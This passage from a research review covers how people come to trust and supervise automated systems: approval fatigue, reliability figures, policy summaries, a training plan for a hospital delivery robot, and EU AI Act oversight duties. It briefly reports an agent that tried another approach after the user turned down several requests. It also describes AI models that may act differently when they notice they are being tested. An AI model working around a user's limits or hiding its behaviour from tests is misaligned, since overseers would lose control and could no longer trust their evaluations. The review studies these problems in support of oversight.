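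Earlier research on security warnings, reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), also found that people become less attentive to repeated warnings. But people can refuse less often for other reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from past approvals could therefore infer preferences its user doesn't have. Refusing a request may not set a clear limit either. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

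Similar changes occur when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of the code changes stayed the same, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which kinds of agent code need no comment. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to count the defects that reviewers let through.

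Some agents now ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which greatly reduces the number of decisions. People also seem to take plans more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. These users were working on their own projects and knew what they wanted, which may explain why they rejected so many plans when He and colleagues found near-universal trust. Many may also have rejected workable plans because they had changed their minds, so the 39% does not measure how well people detect flaws.

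Approving only the plan leaves its execution unchecked. In He and colleagues' study, participants and the assistant produced 717 sound plans, but 235 of these (33%) still led to a wrong result. None of these studies tested whether people read plans less carefully as they see more of them. He and colleagues plotted people's confidence against task order, but they did not examine how much effort people put into reviewing each plan.

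### Delegation over two days

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) provides early evidence on how people's willingness to delegate changes with use. On two consecutive days, ten participants used an agent to schedule four speakers for a university seminar, and simulated speakers answered the emails. The agent proposed a plan, such as asking every speaker for their available dates, and showed which rule it was following. Participants could approve or change the plan, then review the emails. The agent also stopped and asked for guidance when a reply fell outside its rules, such as a speaker's request to present by video.

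Participants' ratings of their own reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7 between the two days (p = 0.02). Their comfort with letting it send emails without confirmation also rose, from roughly 3 to 4.3 out of 7, but did not change detectably for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Participants seem to have distinguished routine messages from those that required judgement, which is a form of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

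Some participants also checked less, or planned to. One expected to spend less time reading individual replies the next day and to look at the communication history instead. Another skimmed other parts of the display because the agent flagged problems. In a separate test, the agent's method for recognising unusual replies was right about 93% of the time, so someone who relied on the flags alone would probably miss a few unusual replies.

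The study is too small and specific to show how delegation usually develops. All ten participants were aged 21 to 30 and used generative AI every day. A bad email could not offend a real speaker, and there was no comparison group. The agent also changed between the sessions, because it kept the rules and email templates that participants had refined on the first day. Participants may have relied on it more because it had become better at doing what they wanted, which would be good calibration, or because they had grown used to clicking "approve". Long and colleagues did not measure how many errors people missed, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Planting one flawed plan in each session would help distinguish them, because people who had stopped paying attention should be less likely to catch the second one.

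## Choosing which facts and behaviours to show in advance

A plan covers one task, but an information sheet for the hospital robot has to prepare the technician for months of runs. The technician will probably remember only a few things from it. The most useful facts and behaviours to include help the technician predict what the robot will do, and especially when it will go wrong.

### What a reliability figure refers to

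A detector that looks for threats can be right in two ways. It can raise the alarm when there is a threat (a hit) or stay silent when there is none (a correct rejection). It can also miss a threat or give a false alarm. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, used a simulated detector that produced 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections in 50 trials. Five different figures describe it:

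| Figure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | How often is the detector right? | 45/50 | 90% |
| Hit rate | If there is a threat, how likely is an alarm? | 14/15 | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate | If there is no threat, how likely is silence? | 31/35 | 89% |
| Positive predictive value | If the alarm sounds, how likely is a threat? | 14/18 | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | If the detector is silent, how likely is it that there is no threat? | 31/32 | 97% |

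A supervisor knows whether the alarm has sounded but not whether there is a threat, so they can act directly on the predictive values. To work these out from the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, they would also need to know how common threats are. Du, Huang and Yang give the example of an airport scanner with a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95%, where 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat and 95 of those set off the alarm, but so do 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 16% of the alarms are real.

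In their experiment, 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while looking for people in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. The detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat. Each student did 50 trials with the detector in the table and 50 with a worse one, which was right 74% of the time. One group learned each detector's overall reliability, another its predictive values, and another its hit and correct rejection rates. The students practised the calculation until they got it right, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout.

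When the worse detector was silent, students who knew the predictive values carried on with the joystick without checking the photographs 84% of the time. Those who knew the overall reliability did so 47% of the time, and those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates 38%. With the better detector, the figures were 91%, 80% and 60%. Students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates also earned fewer points over the two tasks than either other group. The groups did not differ detectably in trust or in how often they acted on an alarm without checking.

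The students may have mistaken the correct rejection rate for the negative predictive value. For the worse detector these were 69% and 92%, so anyone who confused them would have trusted its silence much less than they should have. A similar mistake at the airport would make an officer take alarms too seriously, because the hit rate is 95% but the chance that an alarm signals a real threat is only 16%.

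Du, Huang and Yang treat 92% as the ideal rate of reliance on the worse detector's silence, because silence was right 92% of the time. But the students could not tell which silent trials hid a threat, so checking a random 8% of them would have found very few threats. They would have done better to check all of them or none, depending on whether a look gained more points than it lost. A correct detection earned at most 5 points, and 2 of the 26 silent trials hid a threat, so a look gained less than 0.4 points on average. If it lost more than that in the joystick task, the best rate of reliance was 100%.

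Every group received some kind of figure, so the experiment cannot show whether figures are better than nothing. Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, compared people who received figures with people who received none. Those with figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, but people also learned from the feedback after each trial. The learning models predict this modest early advantage from an introduction.

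Even a predictive value is an average over many different cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Most participants had help from an AI model that was right 80% of the time. One group was told this figure beforehand. Another saw the model's confidence beside each suggestion, and another saw its accuracy for similar individuals, which the researchers estimated by training a second model on the first one's mistakes.

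People who had learned the overall figure followed the model more often than people who saw only its suggestions. The increase was similar whether the model was right or wrong, but was statistically significant only when it was right. The two groups scored almost the same, at 79.6% and 79.0% correct. People who saw the model's confidence scored 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%. Both scores were significantly better than the 78.0% scored by people without AI help. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 80%, so even the best group gained little by using its own judgement.

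Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the model's errors came with a high figure. Compared with people who saw only the suggestions, people who saw case-by-case figures accepted these errors more often and the errors with a low figure less often. A more specific figure therefore helps only to the extent that it is accurate.

### Selecting behaviours from a learned policy

Many robots and game-playing agents learn a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. They learn it by trial and error from rewards, scores that designers attach to outcomes. A policy can cover millions of situations, so nobody can watch what it does in all of them.

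One way to select situations is to ask where the choice of action matters most. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score the importance of a situation as the difference between its best and worst actions:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

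Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead compare the best action with the average one. A situation is critical if the difference exceeds a threshold t:

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Suppose the hospital robot has four possible actions, with these invented values:

| Situation | Go on | Slow down | Stop | Turn left | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
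|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Person steps out ahead | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Stairs on the left | 9 | 9 | 8 | −2 | 11 | 3 |

Both scores put the open corridor last, but they rank the other two situations differently. HIGHLIGHTS puts the stairs first because one action there is disastrous. Huang and colleagues' criterion, with a threshold of 5, counts only the person as critical, because three of the four actions there are bad. If the technician has time for one clip, the person is probably the better choice, since a clip of the robot rolling past stairs shows very little. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, noting that when an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be one it would never consider.

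HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and saves short clips around the situations it scores as most important. These situations can all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new one scores higher. This can leave room for situations that are less important but different.

### Whether the clips improve people's judgement

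Amir and Amir tested their clips with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the first experiment, 40 people watched a five-clip summary of each of two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

With HIGHLIGHTS, people's odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high as with the first clips from each agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips misled people because the best agent took risks early and looked reckless. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was better than HIGHLIGHTS for telling the two weakest agents apart.

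People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers cannot know what a short summary has left out.

A supervisor seldom gets to choose between agents and more often has to decide when to step in. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier studies mainly tested how people perceived an agent's skill.

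In Huang and colleagues' first study, 72 people learned about an agent that played Pong, a simple tennis video game. Some heard only that it won 95% of its games. The others saw hand-assembled sets of critical situations, with at most one error in each set. Everyone then looked at six situations and said whether they would take control in each.

Participants' trust fell sharply when the agent made a wrong move in one of the examples. Their trust did not fall detectably when the examples left out an important situation, although the omission was supposed to warn them that the agent did not recognise the situation as important. Almost half of those who saw only correct examples still wanted to take control in a situation like one they had just watched the agent handle well.

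The second study used two simulated cars that had learned to steer past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640 steps. Their crash rates were too close to distinguish them easily, but the second car failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both cars, either in ten critical situations each, in ten random ones, or in a one-minute drive.

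Only people who had seen the critical situations were significantly more willing to take control from the worse car (p = 0.001). They were also less inclined to take control overall. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. This is the best evidence that selected examples help people decide how much to supervise. However, the main test combined seven situations, so it shows that people were generally more wary of the worse car but doesn't show whether they would have taken over at the right moments. They were also answering questions about still pictures, with nothing else to do.

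*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested this more directly by showing people a summary and asking them to predict the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out. Their predictions depend on how they generalise from the examples as well as on the examples themselves. A technician who sees the robot stop for a nurse may conclude that it stops for people, for anything that moves, or for anything in its path.

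### Written descriptions of behaviour

A written description can state the general rule, so viewers don't have to guess it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) defines behaviour descriptions as details of how a system performs on particular groups of cases, such as "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". It recommends that descriptions be actionable, simple, and limited to behaviours that are common or have serious consequences.

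Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 225 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone, with an AI aid, or with the aid and descriptions of its accuracy. The aid was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 from two groups it handled poorly, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared beside items from these two groups and gave the aid's accuracy on that type of item.

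On the reviews and the birds, people with the aid and descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not do better on the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. They did not do significantly better overall than people with only the aid in any of the tasks. The descriptions clearly helped people correct the aid's errors in only one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change.

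An accurate description can be hard to act on. In the review task, participants were told that the aid was right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks. Because each review was either real or fake, they could have been right about 80% of these by always reversing the aid's answer. Participants did not improve on these reviews, so most of them apparently did not make this inference. An instruction such as "When a review has many exclamation marks, choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than the percentage.

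Cabrera and colleagues' participants also did not have to remember anything or recognise a weak case, because the description appeared when they needed it. A technician who reads about glass doors days before encountering one has to do both. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people such rules beforehand, worded by a language model, and report more accurate teamwork in some tasks. The order of the facts can matter too. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports that people who saw an AI system's weaknesses early underestimated it and relied on it less. A list that opens with five failures may therefore need to include how often the system succeeds.

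### Summaries written by language models

Language models can now write descriptions of an agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 runs of an agent into step-by-step text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's habits. The agents moved around small grids, for example to find a key and unlock a door. The researchers compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people.

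Participants strongly preferred the text, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent. But when asked to pick out the agent from three videos, readers of the text did not do significantly better than viewers of the clips on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one. A developer who relied on preference ratings would have overestimated how much the text helped.

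Experts in training such agents also checked the summaries. On average, the summaries covered 81% of what the experts had noticed themselves, and the experts agreed with 82% of the summaries' points, counting partial agreement as half. Some of the points the experts didn't fully agree with may have been true, since they had watched only about two minutes of video. But all three experts who checked one summary rejected its statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls".

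Several participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. However, GPT-4 Turbo had received only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. The guess could still help people predict the agent, but they should not treat it as a description of how the agent decides.

A newer design, described in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), uses the language model only to turn a user's question into a database query. A separate program then summarises the matching records, so the language model cannot invent a habit. It can still misread the question, in which case the user gets an accurate summary of the wrong records.

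*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. Its 20 participants rated the new summaries as slightly more complete than a simpler kind, but no better in any other respect.

### Easy to understand but wrong

An advance explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does. People can find an explanation clear and convincing without being able to tell whether it is faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with explanations that GPT-4 gave for its own answers to yes-or-no questions. Twenty-eight people saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without the explanation and then with it.

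The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy in predicting the model rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, which overstates a gain of two percentage points. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. Others included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

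Developers can also check faithfulness without a user study. *Report Cards* (2024) ranked language models using only written summaries of their strengths and weaknesses, then compared this ranking with one based on the models' actual answers. The summaries matched actual skill better than a general popularity ranking or a handful of sample answers did. This tests whether summaries put models in the right order, but a supervisor also needs to know which tasks a particular model will get wrong.

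Accurate examples can mislead people about how often things happen, just as staged failures in training can. HIGHLIGHTS makes this error likely because it selects situations by importance, regardless of how common they are. Some of Amir and Amir's participants judged an agent by a single event, such as a ghost catching it. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries show how likely each situation is. A caption under each clip could do this.

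A summary of only common situations would teach the technician almost nothing about when to pay attention to the system. So it makes sense to show a few critical situations alongside an ordinary run, and to label each as critical or ordinary.

The most serious problem is that both HIGHLIGHTS and the method of Huang and colleagues use the agent's own estimates of Q, which may be wrong in the situations where the agent fails. Suppose the robot cannot detect a glass door. It will give its actions the same values there as in an open corridor, including 10 for going on, when the true value of going on might be 0. Neither method will select the glass door, because it scores only 2 for importance. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may not recognise the situations that people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. Combining values would not help if all the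 agents used the same sensor.

Huang and colleagues want people to learn from what a robot's list of critical situations leaves out. If a situation that a person considers critical is missing, the person should be ready to take control there. But in their Pong study, leaving a situation out did not detectably reduce players' trust in the agent. Omissions are also hard to interpret. In the driving study, the researchers sorted each car's most critical situations into ten groups and showed one from each, so a situation could be missing because a similar one was shown instead.

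It is safer to choose some of the situations without using the robot's values. The hospital could ask staff what they would worry about, look through incident records, and run the robot at each kind of door in the building. The sheet could then include the glass door even though the robot treats it as empty space. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that a system's past behaviour only narrows down what it may do in a new environment, so the hospital has to run these tests where the robot will work.

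## Introducing a system to a new setting

A hospital that buys a delivery robot can usually start from the manufacturer's information sheet instead of writing its own. That sheet was written for other buildings and other staff, so the hospital has to decide how much of it still holds, which depends on what is new.

### New people, places, tasks and systems

When a new technician joins a laboratory where the robot has worked for a year, the facts about the robot still hold, and the hospital can add to the manufacturer's sheet how often the robot gets stuck in that building. The technician lacks only first-hand experience of those facts. Colleagues can share some of theirs, though they may also pass on a habit of not watching the robot. People in a different job, such as night cleaners, need different instructions, even though the robot behaves the same way around them.

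When the robot moves to another hospital, rules and causes carry over better than frequencies. Its laser still passes through glass, but its overall reliability depends on the building as well as the robot. Suppose it needs help on 1% of runs without a glass door and on 20% of runs with one. In a hospital where a tenth of the runs pass a glass door, it completes 97% of its runs without help. In a hospital where half of the runs do, the same robot completes 89.5%. A sheet that gave separate rates for runs with and without a glass door would be accurate in both hospitals.

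When the task changes, different parts of the explanation still apply. If the robot starts to carry chemotherapy drugs instead of empty trays, staff still know how it moves, but not how to load it or what to do when it stops at the wrong ward. Errors are also more serious, so checks on the robot that used to be a waste of time may now be worthwhile. Much less carries over when a general-purpose AI assistant is given a new task, because how well it corrects grammar is only weak evidence of how well it plans a trip.

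A software update can make both the sheet and the supervisors' experience out of date. Descriptions of physical limits usually remain accurate, since new software does not make a laser bounce off glass, but descriptions of learned behaviour may not. The most experienced staff then have the most to unlearn. In the beta-binomial model, a technician who has seen 970 successes in 1,000 runs, and then only 90 in 100 after an update, still estimates the robot's reliability at 96.4%. The hospital should therefore tell staff which of their earlier observations no longer apply.

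These kinds of newness often occur together. On a robot's first day in a hospital, the people and the place are new, and often the task is new and the software has been adapted to the building. Handing out the manufacturer's sheet would be enough only if just the people were new.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People do not keep their experiences with a system on different tasks entirely separate. Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether beliefs about an AI system carry over from one task to another. Their 240 American participants used what appeared to be one assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a one-day trip and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in one of six orders, with ten trials per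 task. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

People who ended one task with a belief about the assistant's accuracy that was 10 percentage points higher tended to start the next task with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The coefficient was 0.30 in the main analysis and 0.43 in a simpler one. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing that the assistant is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is right 45% of the time. If both then use the same assistant to plan trips, their starting beliefs about its accuracy would differ by 12 to 17 points.

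Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If one company built the whole assistant, poor performance on grammar is some reason to expect less of it on other tasks. How much carry-over is justified depends on how closely an assistant's accuracy in one task correlates with its accuracy in others, which participants could not have known when they started.

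Some of the link may also come from people who rate everything highly. The main analysis accounts for these differences, which may be why its coefficient is smaller. The random task order provides a cleaner test, because chance decided whether someone did a task with 30% accuracy or one with 90% accuracy just before trip planning.

The paper is confusing about how the previous task's actual accuracy affected starting beliefs. It reports no significant effect when the researchers used actual accuracy in place of the earlier belief (p = 0.459), but an effect when they left the earlier belief out. Those sound like the same analysis. The first one probably included both measures, since Biswas and colleagues conclude that actual accuracy mattered only through what people had come to believe.

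People adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the Bayesian model prescribes, so a belief from the previous task lasts longer than it should. If two people start 15 points apart and each gives their starting belief the weight of 20 observations, ten trials should reduce the gap to 10 points, but at half the Bayesian rate it would still be 12.5.

People's beliefs also affected whether they let the assistant answer. The coefficients imply that people who rated its accuracy 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, at a given level of self-confidence. Being 10 points more self-confident lowered the odds by about 14%. A carry-over of 3 or 4 points would therefore raise the odds by only 6% to 8%. The effect would be larger after an extreme experience, as in the example of the two trip planners, where the odds would differ by roughly 25% to 40%.

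The experiment always paired each task with the same level of accuracy, so it cannot show whether a bad experience carries over more than a good one. It also did not test the obvious remedy of telling people at the start of each task how well the assistant performs on it.

People can even carry their beliefs about one system over to another. Biswas and colleagues review a study by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and others, people who saw one AI system do harm came to distrust AI systems in general, and they generalised less when a human did the harm. If the hospital's floor-cleaning robot has blocked the corridors all year, staff may well be somewhat distrustful of the delivery robot from the start.

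### From a car to the pavement

Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, studied what happens when people switch between automated vehicles. Forty-eight people wore virtual-reality headsets on a moving platform and took simulated rides in an automated car and in a small automated vehicle that drives on the pavement among pedestrians. Half rode in the car in the morning and the pavement vehicle in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers told participants that both vehicles were 100% reliable but still needed monitoring.

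Of the 24 people who began with the car, 13 said in interviews that their trust had carried over to the pavement vehicle, and 4 said that it had not. The other 7 gave no usable answer. Some people's trust carried over because they assumed that the same developers had made both vehicles. One of the 4 whose trust had not carried over found pavements "too spontaneous" to compare with roads. A hospital would want its staff to recognize, as that person did, that they can't assume similar software will work as well in a new place.

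The questionnaire results give little support to the interview findings. Hunter and colleagues compared people who rode in the pavement vehicle after the car with people who rode in it first. They compared five aspects of trust at four points in the session, separately for people who preferred cautious driving and people who preferred assertive driving, which makes 40 tests.

Two of the 40 tests were significant, and both concerned trust in the developers' intentions among people who preferred cautious driving. Before their first ride on the pavement, for example, those who knew the car averaged 6.58 and the others 5.71 (p = 0.023). But chance alone would produce about two significant results, and each test compared 6 people with 12.

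If the result is real, it fits Lee and See's distinction between trust in a maker's purpose, which can carry over from one product to another, and trust in performance, which should depend on the product. It is consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that drivers who trusted a brand also trusted its imagined driverless car. Neither vehicle in Hunter and colleagues' study ever failed, so the study cannot show whether distrust carries over as well.

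### Tests and everyday use

The failure rate on the manufacturer's sheet may also be wrong because the tests did not resemble everyday use. A test corridor has no trolleys abandoned at shift change. After a month of use, the robot's sensors may be dirty, and staff may have learned to step in front of it to make it stop. These differences would make the tested failure rate too low, but engineers also test difficult cases on purpose, which raises it, so the rate could be wrong in either direction.

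One way to use such a figure is to count the manufacturer's test runs as a smaller number of local runs. Suppose the hospital decides that 2,000 runs elsewhere are as informative as 50 runs in its own corridors. After 50 local runs, it should give the two records equal weight. This ratio is a judgement about how similar the buildings are, but choosing one explicitly is better than counting all 2,000 runs as local or ignoring them.

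AI models add a further problem, because some now produce text suggesting that they are being tested. A model may produce such text without behaving differently because of the test. But if its behavior does change, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise description of how it behaves in tests.

A simple delivery robot cannot tell when it is being tested, so the hospital only has to consider how its conditions differ from those of the tests. An AI agent may recognize a test and behave differently, so someone introducing one should give more weight to records of ordinary use and expect to revise the description after the agent starts work.

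### A plan for a hospital delivery robot

The following plan is for the technician's hospital. Most of the evidence for it comes from simulators and laboratory tasks, so applying that evidence to a real robot on a ward requires judgement. The intervals and numbers of runs are also judgements, except where a calculation supports them.

**Before the robot arrives.** The hospital runs it, without patients nearby, at every kind of door, lift and crossing in the building. The robot's own estimates of which situations matter cannot replace these runs, since they may treat a glass door as open space. Where possible, the hospital then removes the hazard. Unlike a warning, an opaque strip across a glass door at the height of the laser works even when nobody is looking. Staff then receive a short sheet such as this one, with invented figures:

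> The robot carries trays between the laboratory and the wards. It stops for people and keeps out of the yellow zone. In 300 trial runs in this building, it needed help 9 times, mostly at lifts. It avoids people and trolleys well, but it cannot detect clear glass. If it heads for a glass door or the yellow zone, press the red button. You do not need to watch it in open corridors.

The sheet includes the words "however well it avoids people and trolleys" because drivers on the Swedish test track seem to have concluded that a car that followed another car well would also avoid a bag on the road. It states the technician's duty because drivers in Russell and colleagues' study took their hands off the wheel after hearing an accurate but favourable description. It lists the system's limits because trust kept falling among drivers in Beggiato and Krems' study whose description had omitted them.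 But the hospital should not exaggerate the limits as a precaution, because Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that low expectations can persist after days of better performance.

The last sentence of the sheet is the riskiest. It is meant to let technicians get on with their work, and the hospital should include it only if the trial runs in open corridors went well.

Managers could also ask staff which robots they have used before and explain how the new one differs. Biswas and colleagues' results give reason to expect carry-over from earlier robots, but nobody has shown that such a conversation reduces it.

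Each technician supervises ten practice runs. In one, the robot heads for a sheet of clear plastic, and in another it leaves a tray on the wrong bench without any alarm. The technician does not know which runs these will be. Drivers who had prepared for a takeover handled their first one better, and Bahner and colleagues' students were far less likely to overlook a missed alarm if they had encountered some in training. The two staged failures involve different functions because those students did not apply what they had learned about alarms to diagnoses. Afterwards, the trainer explains that the failures were staged and that such failures are rare in normal use, and says how rare. Bahner and colleagues also used two failures in ten, which may not be the best proportion.

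During the first runs, an escort with no other job walks beside the robot. The technician should not be the only safeguard at this stage, because Mangalindan and Srivastava's small study suggests that people busy with their own task may leave a robot alone. The escort counts how often the robot has passed each kind of obstacle, not how many days it has worked, because Walker and colleagues argue that experience consists of distinct situations.

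If the robot passes glass doors 60 times without a failure, its failure rate there is probably below 5% per pass, because a robot with a 5% failure rate would complete 60 passes without failing only 4.6% of the time. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how serious a failure would be. No realistic number of escorted runs can rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 passes, so the hospital has to rely on the strips, a low speed and the stop button to protect against failures that rare. After the first 60 passes, the escort could join one run in five, chosen at random, for another month.

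The robot could also announce where it is going. In Hunter and colleagues' study, 14 of the 48 participants spoke well of the vehicles' voice alerts, but 10 found them barely noticeable, easy to ignore or redundant. One said they had perhaps helped at the beginning but were "very unnecessary" by the end. It seems sensible for the robot to speak on every run during the first week and then only near lifts and glass doors, though no experiment has compared such schedules.

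Over two months, drivers in the study by Beggiato and colleagues tended to forget system limits they had not encountered. In the study by Beggiato and Krems, drivers were less alert by their second drive to problems they had been warned about but had not encountered. The hospital should repeat the warning about glass after two weeks and then monthly, and say each time that a long run without a failure is normal. If every warning were repeated this often, people would learn to ignore them, so the reminders should cover only failures that staff have not seen recently.

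A sign on the glass door may work better than any message, because people see it when they need it. Staff should also repeat the practice with the plastic sheet every six months. Otherwise, they will practise stopping the robot only when it fails, which is rare. The Berlin students gained less from practice in the repairs that their aid had taken over.

**A new explanation.** Some events should lead the hospital to explain the robot again instead of repeating the old sheet:

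- After an update to navigation or sensing, staff need to know what has changed and which of their old observations no longer count.
- A new route or building work calls for new trial runs, and for a note about any new hazard.
- A new kind of cargo calls for an explanation of what a wrong or late delivery would now cost.
- New staff, and people returning after a long absence, need the practice as well as the sheet.
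- After any kind of failure that the sheet did not mention, everyone should hear what happened and whether the cause has gone. Ebinger and colleagues suggest such help after failures, but did not test it.
- If the robot fails more often than the sheet says, the sheet is wrong and staff should hear the new figure.

The last of these needs a threshold. If staff log 200 runs a week and the sheet gives a failure rate of 3%, they should expect about six failures a week. If the true rate is still 3%, the chance of 12 or more failures in a week is just under 2%, so a rule that calls for a review at 12 would give about one false alarm a year.

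Two months after the robot's arrival, the hospital could stage another failure without telling the technicians, with an escort ready to stop the robot. The hospital would learn much more from the share of technicians who intervene in time than from a trust questionnaire. A hospital with many wards could also send the monthly reminders to a random half of them and compare the results. This would cost little and provide evidence about reminders that none of the long studies of drivers offers.

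### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes several duties to inform and prepare supervisors, but most of them did not yet apply in December 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In the Act, a provider is roughly the company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

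| Duty | Mainly on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Already applies |
| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign competent people to oversight (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

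The earlier date applies to systems used in listed fields such as employment and education, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The Act therefore imposes no new duties when only the place or the staff using the system changes.

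Article 13 comes closest to regulating advance explanations. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. A sheet that gave only an average reliability and omitted the glass doors would not meet these requirements. But the instructions go to the deployer, so a technician may never see them.

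According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must be provided to the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override its output and stop it. Article 26, as given on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* page, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

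The literacy duty applies to far more systems but demands less. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, in light of their training and the context of use, but it expressly does not require them to guarantee any level of literacy. The European Union explains in the regulation's recitals that the stricter earlier version created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. Even under that version, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* stated that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge.

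General AI literacy may not help supervisors much either. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants expected the assistant to be 2.3 points more accurate for each additional point they scored on an AI literacy questionnaire. The assistant got 70% of the grammar questions wrong, so higher expectations would have been further from the truth for anyone who already overestimated it.

The hospital robot largely falls outside these articles. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, so Articles 13 and 14 will not bind the maker of a robot that counts as machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation lists the parts of the Act that these requirements must reflect but omits Article 26, so the machinery rules might never require the hospital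 to choose trained overseers. Workplace safety law may require training anyway.

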